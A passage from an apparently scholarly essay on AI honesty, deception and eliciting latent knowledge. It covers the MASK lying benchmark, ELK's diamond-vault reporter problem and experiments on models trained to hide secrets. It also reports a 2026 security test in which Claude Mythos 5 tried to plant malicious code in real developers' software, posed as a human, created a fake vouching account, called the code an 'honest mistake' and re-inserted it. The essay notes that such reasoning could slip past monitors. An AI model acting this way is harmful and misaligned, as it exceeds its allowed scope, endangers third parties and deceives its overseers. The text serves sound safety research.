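Honesty is saying what one believes, so a model can be honest only if it has beliefs. Truthfulness is saying what is true, and a model can have either trait without the other. A model that repeats an error from a textbook it was trained on may be honest but not truthful. If a model outputs a true statement that it represents as false, in order to mislead somebody, it is dishonest and only accidentally truthful.

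Externalism affects truth and honesty differently. When the model from Earth says that a lake on Twin Earth is full of water, its sentence is false, although the same sentence from the local model is true. But if both models have beliefs, both are being honest, because in each model the sentence and the belief are about the same liquid. An investigator who could see only the models' internals could therefore sometimes establish that a model was honest without knowing whether its sentence was true.

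A third norm forbids deception, which can be defined by its effects. In *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues define it as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the deceiver to have beliefs. Hoverflies, for example, have no sting, but their wasp-like yellow and black bands have persisted because they mislead birds that have learned to avoid wasps. Similarly, if human raters reward answers that leave them wrongly confident, training could select outputs *because* they mislead.

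This norm also covers true statements. Suppose a coding assistant deletes the one test that its program fails and reports that all the tests pass. The report is true and the assistant may well represent it as true, but the user will draw a false conclusion from it. Without the words "systematically" and "in pursuit of", the definition by effects would make any clear sentence deceptive if somebody misread it.

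Developers have written honesty rules for their own models. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Role-play and one-sided essays that a user has requested are exempt because they aren't sincere assertions. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding in an important way. Both companies also want accurate answers, but an innocent mistake doesn't break either company's honesty rules.

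### The charge of bullshit

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024) that neither "lie" nor the usual "hallucination" suits a chatbot's false statements. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which a speaker produces without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than to convey the truth.

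The invented court case fits this description well. A model can produce a citation in the right form for a case that doesn't exist, and it may do so by the same process that produces genuine citations.

One objection is that the category of soft bullshit is too broad, because it includes the output of anything with no concern for truth, even a parrot or dice with words on their faces. Frankfurt was complaining about people who could have cared about the truth and didn't, so his term is a much weaker criticism of something that has no attitudes at all. If models do have attitudes, researchers have to find out whether they respond to truth, since a model's design doesn't settle this.

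The evidence from truth probes and coding agents is mixed, but it counts against a blanket verdict. The charge seems wrong when an agent tests its program and corrects the errors. It is more plausible when a model answers an obscure question despite having no relevant information. Hicks and colleagues may therefore be right about many individual outputs but wrong about the system as a whole.

### When a model has its own standard for "safe"

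The ordinary definition of a lie assumes that the speaker believes or disbelieves exactly what the sentence means. Externalism allows the content of the speaker's belief to differ from the meaning of the sentence. For example, a coding assistant's training might have rewarded programs for passing tests, so its internal state for "safe" tracks whether a program passes its tests. It reviews a program that passes every test but would let an attacker read other people's passwords, and it reports, "The code is safe."

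Deference gives the word its public meaning, which is roughly that the program has no serious weakness that an attacker could exploit. The sentence is therefore false. Whether the assistant was honest depends on what its state represents:

1. On Burge's view, the assistant could have the public concept and apply it badly, as the patient did with arthritis. It then believes that the code is safe, and this belief is false. It has been honest but not truthful.
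2. On a teleosemantic view, the state may represent only that the program passes its tests, because that is what training selected it for. The assistant's belief is then true, but its sentence says something else. It has asserted something that it doesn't believe, though it doesn't believe it to be false either. This isn't a lie on the ordinary definition, but it also isn't honest in the strict sense of saying what one believes.

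The case is more serious if the assistant has also registered the weakness but doesn't connect it with the word "safe". A manager who privately uses "safe" to mean "passed inspection" can't excuse a false assurance by appealing to that meaning if he knows that customers take the word to mean more. The assistant has this excuse only if it doesn't represent how users understand the word.

Researchers could test for that by telling the assistant that "safe" excludes known weaknesses. Accepting the correction would be a sign of deference. They could also ask it to review the same program as somebody else's work. If it then called the program unsafe, it would have access to the public standard but be failing to apply it to its own work.

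A researcher who only asked "Is the code safe?" in a neutral setting would miss this. The assistant would answer yes again, and a truth probe might also classify the sentence as true, since the assistant marks it as true. The researcher would have to ask about the password weakness without using the word "safe" to discover the difference.

### The MASK benchmark

Comparing a model's answers across settings is nevertheless the most developed way to measure honesty. Many earlier tests of "honesty" in fact measured accuracy, so that a model could appear more honest just by knowing more. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate the two. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that is intended to make someone believe it. Their test has three steps:

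1. **Apply pressure.** The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. One proposition, for example, concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.)
2. **Elicit the belief.** In neutral prompts, researchers ask about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
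3. **Compare.** Another language model extracts the position that each answer takes, and a program checks whether the answer under pressure contradicts the belief. An evasive answer doesn't count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models for which they list exact rates, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5. These models are now old, so we can learn little from these rates about current ones. The more lasting result comes from a comparison of 27 models, in which those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

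Part of the second correlation could come from the scoring. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasions and cases without a belief both raise it. A model that never gave consistent answers would have a perfect score. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more opportunities to lie by this definition. Ren and colleagues also calculate lie rates that leave out the cases without a belief. In the main results, no model was explicitly honest more than 46 per cent of the time, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4 came from cases in which it neither lied nor was explicitly honest.

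The test counts a consistent answer given without pressure as a belief. This is close to the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, and Ren and colleagues say they are setting aside whether models believe things as humans do. But a test that defines belief this way can't distinguish a liar from a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter gives whichever answer suits the situation, which could be the accurate one when the question is neutral and the false one under pressure. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence that the model was still tracking the truth while it wrote the false answer.

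A follow-up test supplies some evidence, though it isn't decisive. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to take it out of its role. Its reports of having lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. But a model could give the same reports by comparing its earlier statement with the facts, even if it hadn't represented the statement as false when it made it.

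Ren and colleagues built intention into their examples, rather than testing for it, by choosing situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes its six categories. One has the model continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and another has it write disinformation. In these cases the user already knows, or doesn't care, that the text is false, and any victims are people who may read it later. The model is like a speechwriter whose client wants a false statistic. The speechwriter has done something wrong, but the client will be the one asserting the statistic. In a third category, the prompt privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This is much closer to an ordinary lie, although researchers don't elicit a belief here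 because the prompt has already stated the facts.

Some evidence suggests that lying in these tests reflects a choice between goals. Models that more strongly preferred honest outcomes to dishonest ones in a separate test also lied less. Telling two small Llama models to be honest and truthful raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training that pushed their activations towards those produced by an "honest" prompt raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, but neither method eliminated lying.

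Lie detectors that read activations might avoid the need for a neutral question. But their designers still need clear examples of lies to test them on, which again raises the problem of defining a lie. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed on characters with false beliefs. A model that plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the moon landing hasn't obviously lied, though, because the character is sincere and a user who asked for the character has not been deceived. If a detector doesn't flag the denial, it has missed a false statement but has arguably classified its honesty correctly.

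### The incident of July 2026

A security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a less artificial case. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

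In the worst run, the task's instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. After failing by other means, the model tried to plant malicious code in unrelated developers' software, which it thought the test network used. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model submitted the code, e-mailed the maintainers while posing as a human user, and created a second account to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

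Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The e-mails violated the truthfulness norm whatever theory of the model's mind we hold, because the model wasn't a human user and the second account didn't belong to an independent person. A norm defined purely by effects is harder to apply, since the attempt failed. Under that norm, the model's messages can count as deceptive only because of the effects such messages tend to have.

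"Dishonesty" also requires that the model represented what it was saying as false. There is good evidence that it did so when it made its claims about the code. If it had taken the malicious code for a mistake, it would have had no reason to restore it while appearing to fix it. On any view that attributes beliefs to systems that behave this way, the model lied about the code.

It is much less clear what the model believed about the *maintainer*. It called the people it was targeting "personas", and in its reasoning it often described them as simulated parts of the test. If it believed that, its messages might be more like bluffs in a game than attempts to trick a person. In August, AISI said it was not yet sure "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario" (quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*,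 2026).

Externalism implies that the name in the model's e-mails referred to a real developer, even if the model took the maintainer for a fictional character, because its use of the name led back to that person's account. Its judgement that the maintainer was simulated was therefore a false judgement about a real person, not a true one about an imaginary character. Luke was wrong about Peano in the same way. But externalism doesn't settle whether the model sincerely made that judgement.

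Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to find out for AISI. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

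With about four insertions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it attacked every time it was left to carry on. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two of the other models showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour.

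On MASK's definition of belief, the model's answers show that it believed the maintainer was real. An interpretivist would hesitate to agree, because the model acted as if it believed otherwise, or perhaps as if it had a goal that mattered more to it than the harm. A simpler explanation is that the direct question may have prompted the model to weigh evidence it otherwise ignored, since the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same summary. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model. Failing to consider whether someone is real is reckless, but it isn't lying.

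Anthropic's replays suggest that the thought that real people might be harmed can affect what the model does if it arises early. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, and in 13 per cent after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention this possible harm. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

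Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the model of motivated reasoning. It gave poor arguments for its belief that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human developers also have. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the maintainer being simulated. Random errors would not all favour the conclusion that let the model continue.

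If motivated reasoning is the right explanation, the private reasoning may not contain lies even though the e-mails do. A person who talks himself into a convenient falsehood believes it when he repeats it, which makes such cases hard to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing in an earlier incident, because its reasoning made the actions look acceptable. A monitor that looks for statements the model represents as false would have the same weakness. It would need to check the reasoning against the evidence the model had, which is closer to Evans and colleagues' standard of negligence than to a test for lies.

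## Getting a model to report what it knows

A monitor can check a model's reasoning against its evidence only if people can see and understand that evidence. The researchers who studied Mythos 5 could read what the model had read. Nobody could make this check on a system that took in far more data than people can follow, or understood it much better than they do. Such a system might have latent knowledge, which is information that a model has and uses but does not report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem of getting at this information.

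### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. It works in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes some camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
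3. Software searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of, and carries them out.

The search might find actions that let a thief hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens and take the real one. The footage would still look good, so people would approve. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a better search could find ways to get around those too. Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

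The predictor may contain the information that people lack. If the photograph later falls down, for example, the predictor can predict the empty pedestal only by keeping track of the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal states. People could ask the reporter "Is the diamond still there?" before approving a plan.

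This assumes that the predictor knows about the diamond and not just about images. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, a model that receives pixels needs the right training history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they say one sign of it is a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with the diamond's location and improves the model's performance because of that correlation. This sign closely resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's information and selection conditions. A predictor could meet both conditions if thefts often affected later footage.

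### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases people can check and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's states that corresponds to the diamond and uses it to report where the diamond is. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and predicts what a person would conclude from seeing them.

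Suppose people label 10,000 cases. In 7,000 the diamond is plainly in place, and in 3,000 a thief plainly takes it. In case 10,001, the photograph hides the theft.

| Reporter | 7,000 cases with the diamond in place | 3,000 visible thefts | Training score | Case 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No | 10,000 | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | 10,000 | Yes |

Both reporters have a perfect score, so the labels don't favour the translator. Another 10,000 cases of the same kind wouldn't change this. Including hidden thefts would favour the simulator, because people would label them "Yes" and the simulator would predict their mistake. If people had been fooled in 20 of the original cases, the translator would have scored 9,980 and the simulator 10,000. Raters' predictable mistakes about rain favoured a state that tracked their opinions in the same way.

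*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results. It represents the situation as a causal diagram in which the reward can depend only on what the evaluator observes. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, any agent that performs as well as possible under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training process doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others.

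The second result shows only that training *may* produce a simulator. Real training methods tend towards some solutions more than others, and it isn't clear which reporter they would favour. More encouragingly, Friedl and colleagues also prove that a capable enough agent with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But this works only where the evaluator can tell which answers are true.

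### Whether the meaning of "diamond" helps

Externalism gives a good reason to think that the simulator makes a mistake in case 10,001, even if nobody could ever tell that the diamond had gone. Just as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone could tell it from XYZ, "diamond" refers to diamonds even when the speaker can't distinguish one from a photograph. So "the diamond is there" doesn't just mean that everything looks as it should, and the question of whether it is there has a right answer that the person asking may be unable to recognise. Christiano and colleagues build this into their problem by requiring the question to be unambiguously about something "out there" in the world.

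The simulator's "Yes" is a false answer to the question asked if the word has its public meaning, and an answer to a different question if it means only that a person would think the diamond was there.

Externalism does not solve the training problem, though. The people who labelled the 10,000 cases were referring to diamonds, but that does not ensure that a reporter trained on their labels has learned to answer questions about diamonds. Two groups of labellers could give the same labels in all 10,000 cases even if one used "diamond" for diamonds and the other used it for anything that looks like a diamond on the vault's camera. The same training would then produce reporters with identical weights, like the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth. In case 10,001, the right answer to the first group's question is "No" and to the second group's is "Yes", so at least one group would get a wrong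 answer.

What "diamond" refers to determines which answer is right, but it doesn't affect the training algorithm, which receives only the labels. Teleosemantics doesn't change this. It might give the reporter's "Yes" the function of indicating a diamond, since diamonds explained most of the labels and people's beliefs were only the link between the diamonds and the reward. The simulator would then have misrepresented the vault. But having a function doesn't guarantee performing it, just as a frog whose cells have the function of detecting prey still strikes at pellets.

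Explaining the question more carefully doesn't help either. If someone asks, "Do you mean the actual diamond, and not a picture of it?", the simulator will say yes, because it answers as a person who had watched the footage would.

Friedl and colleagues prove the same point more generally. They assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and that every question unambiguously names one of them. These assumptions rule out any problem about reference, but the simulator is still possible. The developers need some way for the diamond itself to affect training when they can't see what has happened to it.

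### Better labels and penalties

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. They want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so a single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal.

One proposal is to have someone operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't consider. They will miss the tampering, but the operator's label will be correct. This penalizes a reporter that simulates those observers, but not one that simulates an extremely careful person who checks all 100 flaws. The second reporter will still fail if the system later exploits physics that nobody understands. AI assistants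 could teach people more, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people.

Other proposals penalize a reporter for how it works, so that training would prefer the translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a complete model of how people reason | Translating from a huge predictor could be even more complex |
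| Computing time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases might be quick to simulate |
| Reading late stages of the prediction | The translator can stop before the predictor has worked out the footage | A reporter can stop as soon as it is clear that people will be fooled |
| Inconsistent answers | The simulator reports tampering only when people would notice it | A reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent |

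None of these penalties works in every case, but Christiano and colleagues think that penalizing computing time and inconsistency at least makes the simulator's task harder. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case existed. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as open in 2026.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model how good the oversight is each time. This gives the model examples of how answers should change as evaluators improve. The goal is for the model to then answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model might instead learn to simulate the best evaluator seen in training.

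### When the human concept runs out

Anyone who knew the facts of the theft behind the photograph would agree that the diamond was gone. But if someone replaced a chair piece by piece with matching parts between 7:05 and 7:06, people might disagree about whether it was the same chair. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would still be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They therefore care less about whether the word "same" applies than about why things look as they do.

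In another example from Christiano and colleagues, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI system knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the system whether there was miasma. If the word refers to whatever causes such outbreaks, the answer is yes. Christiano and colleagues lean towards this answer, though they would want the system to say "no" if a poisoner had used the guest list to target the guests. But people today generally say that miasma never existed. The word's history mixes a real pattern of illness with a false theory, so it may not settle what the word refers to.

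Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to *narrow* elicitation, which covers questions that would have clear answers for someone who understood what was happening. They therefore don't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure. They hope narrow elicitation is enough for safety, because a system that reliably kept people alive and well would give them time to work out the harder questions.

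Even a clear question can be hard to answer if the model's categories differ from ours. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a model's description of the world match human concepts. If the predictor represented only atoms, for example, it would still have enough information to locate the diamond, but the reporter would need a complicated calculation to extract it. Another system might predict what societies do from principles about how ideas spread, without representing individual people. It might then have no information about whether a particular person was safe.

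Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier differences, where the model's categories can't be described as simply more or less detailed than ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think some of a model's contents could match no human concept. Friedl and colleagues ask what would then count as an honest answer to a question about something that corresponds to nothing in the model's picture of the world.

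### Whether easy cases can settle hard ones

One argument tries to show that no method could reliably extend human concepts from easy cases to hard ones. It begins by supposing that such a method exists and draws out the consequences:

1. The method takes a predictor and a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases, and produces a reporter.
2. The reporter is *safe*, meaning that it never says "Yes" when the right answer is "No". It also *generalizes*, meaning that it correctly says "Yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
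3. Because the reporter is safe, we can add the new case to the labelled set and run the method again.
4. If we keep doing this, the reporter eventually answers every case correctly, although people labelled only the easy ones.
5. Some of those answers depend on what people value, and the easy labels contained too little information about that. It is therefore hard to believe that such a method exists.

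As an example of the last step, suppose a surgical robot rebuilds a dog as its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it will starve because the molecules in ordinary food are the wrong way round for its body. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of healthy dogs and safe diamonds without ever showing that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds.

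The argument assumes that every case has a right answer. It also assumes that the predictor computes something close enough to what the reporter needs, and that both guarantees still hold each time the labelled set grows. Even with these assumptions, the argument doesn't derive a formal contradiction.

Step 4 also has a gap. In each round, a method might learn only to handle footage with one more second of blank film at the end. It would then keep generalizing forever without reaching the cases where a theft is hidden. Ruling this out would require the method to solve some minimum share of the remaining cases in each round.

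Another reply is that repetition can't create information. If each new label were 99 per cent certain, and the errors were independent, the chance that 100 of them were all correct would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so near-certainty about each label is not enough. But this calculation doesn't measure how much the original labels implied, and many rounds of the method might just be a slow way of working that out.

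The best reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could output "unclear" for the mirrored dog and give a definite answer about the hidden theft, and people could approve only plans that received a definite "Yes". This fits the aim of narrow elicitation. But the reporter would have to recognise which cases were unclear, and the mirrored dog would look clear to anyone who didn't know about the molecules.

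Two rules can agree in every easy case and disagree in a hard one, as the translator and simulator do, so the easy cases alone can't show which one a model has learned. The same is true of all learning. Endlessly many rules fit any set of labelled photographs of cats and dogs, yet networks learn to sort new photographs well because their training favours some rules over others. The important question is whether training favours the right rule in the vault.

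Some researchers hope that certain categories are natural enough for any good learner to find, an idea often called the natural abstraction hypothesis. All diamonds, for example, have the same crystal structure and so are alike in hardness and many other ways, which makes it useful to group them together. David Lewis argued that naturalness also helps determine what our words refer to. If both ideas are right, the feature of the world that helps "diamond" refer to diamonds would also help a network learn the category, and a few labels might be enough to connect the word to the network's category.

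The evidence for this is mixed, since many of the similarities reported between different models disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. In the vault case, there is also the problem that the category "what people would believe" is very useful to a system that learns from people, so it may be just as natural as *diamond*. Naturalness could then rule out strange rules about blank film without ruling out either the translator or the simulator.

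### Models trained to make mistakes

Researchers can test some of this by training a model to give answers that the researchers know are wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models of up to 12 billion parameters, using 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, the first digit of the sum was one too high, so 25 + 31 = 66 counted as true.

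They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one. On the hard questions, a probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

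In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's output were nearly always the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. In Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. This is encouraging because it shows that a probe can generalize as intended even when its training labels don't require it. But the experiment didn't test whether a probe would track what a human evaluator would believe, which is the alternative that matters most in the vault. The truth may also have been unusually easy to find because the models had received correct labels for Alice's questions.

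Mallen and colleagues also recorded the normal pattern of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and looked for departures from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without looking for the right answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge") applies a similar idea to the vault, aiming to separate cases where the predictor forecasts that the diamond will remain from cases where it forecasts that the diamond will only appear to remain. A warning that the forecast was produced in an unusual way could be useful even if nobody had found a representation of the diamond.

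### Models trained to keep a secret

In later experiments, models had to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by prompting the model and by examining its activations.

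The same group made the test broader and harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One type of model again kept a secret word. Another followed a hidden instruction in its prompt, and a third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models given the same information openly, so they had learned the secrets. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using various techniques.

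Techniques that controlled only the text the model had to continue worked best, with success rates above 90 per cent for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. They did worse on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Reading activations usually helped the auditor too, but less. When someone asks directly for the secret, the model can refuse without using it, so the secret may not appear in the activations at all. Researchers can therefore miss what a model knows if they examine its activations when it isn't using that knowledge.

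For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the types of model only on material related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read. For the later version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The secrets still came from a single round of training, and the researchers note that secrets which arose more naturally might be spread more widely through a network.

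### Networks that describe activations

An auditor who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in English about another model's activations. An oracle begins as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers add that model's activations to the oracle's own at marked places in a prompt, then follow them with a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the oracles on about a million examples, including exercises in predicting the text around an activation and questions about a model's instructions.

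The oracle then had to find secrets in models trained to hide them, although its own training had included no activations from such models. It found the hidden instruction in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. It found the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the earlier method.

An auditor also needs to know when to trust an oracle. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking four oracles how confident they were gave no useful information. Listing the possible secret words and having the oracle score each one worked much better. Without a list, the best guide was how often 20 answers to the same question agreed. But an auditor can't list the possibilities if the model uses a category that nobody has thought of, and agreement can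 mislead because an oracle could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

A wrong or missing answer doesn't show that the information is absent either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activation contains them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that descriptions can also add plausible details that the activation doesn't support. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that these details may come from the describing network's own knowledge.

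Training Anthropic's verbalizer, unlike training an oracle, doesn't require questions with known answers. But a description that lets the reconstructor rebuild an activation may still be uninformative, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Chalnev tested a similar system in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

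Training could turn ordinary words into a private code. If the verbalizer learned to write "rain" whenever that helped the reconstructor rebuild a certain vector, a teleosemanticist might say the word now meant something about the vector rather than the weather. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, discourage this by first training the verbalizer on summaries of text and then penalizing it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The descriptions remain readable, and their false claims usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in a text about a royal dynasty. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

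The best evidence that these descriptions are accurate comes from checks that don't depend on them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plans for a poem, rebuilt activations from the edited description, and used them to alter the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

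It is harder to check whether a model silently suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly access the model's beliefs to compare them with the descriptions. Besides the gap between tests and real conversations, they show that descriptions mention such suspicions less often when researchers make the tests more realistic. We would expect this if the verbalizer were reporting the model's suspicions, but also if it were making a version of the human simulator's mistake, by reconstructing the text from the activation and then judging how artificial the text looked.

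### What a planted answer can't test

Secret-keeping models partly avoid this problem, because the secret word doesn't appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on 12 such models, whose secrets were "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers hadn't been retrained for these models, but their descriptions named the right word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions tested. However, if a model has given good hints, a verbalizer could recover the hints and guess the word, as a human reader could. The stronger tests use text that gives no clue, such as a bare refusal.

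*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the main one withholds. The persona can draw on the model's internal states without an outside network to interpret them. Researchers would still need to know some of the hidden information to check what the persona reports.

Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments depend on known answers because nobody could grade the results in a field where even experts struggle. One compromise is to train a reporter on labels from people who know less than the model, then have experts grade its answers. This could show whether the reporter has learned to simulate the labellers, but not whether it would simulate the experts in cases where they were also wrong.

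Grading against known answers also leaves ontology identification mostly untested. A secret word, a user's gender and an instruction to reply in Polish are all familiar concepts, so these experiments test whether researchers can uncover a concept that a model has learned to conceal, not whether they can understand an unfamiliar one. To test that, researchers could train a model to rely on an invented category, such as one that includes drizzle and burst pipes but not tropical downpours. They would know the rule, but a verbalizer would have to describe it without a ready-made word. This would still only test categories that people can define.
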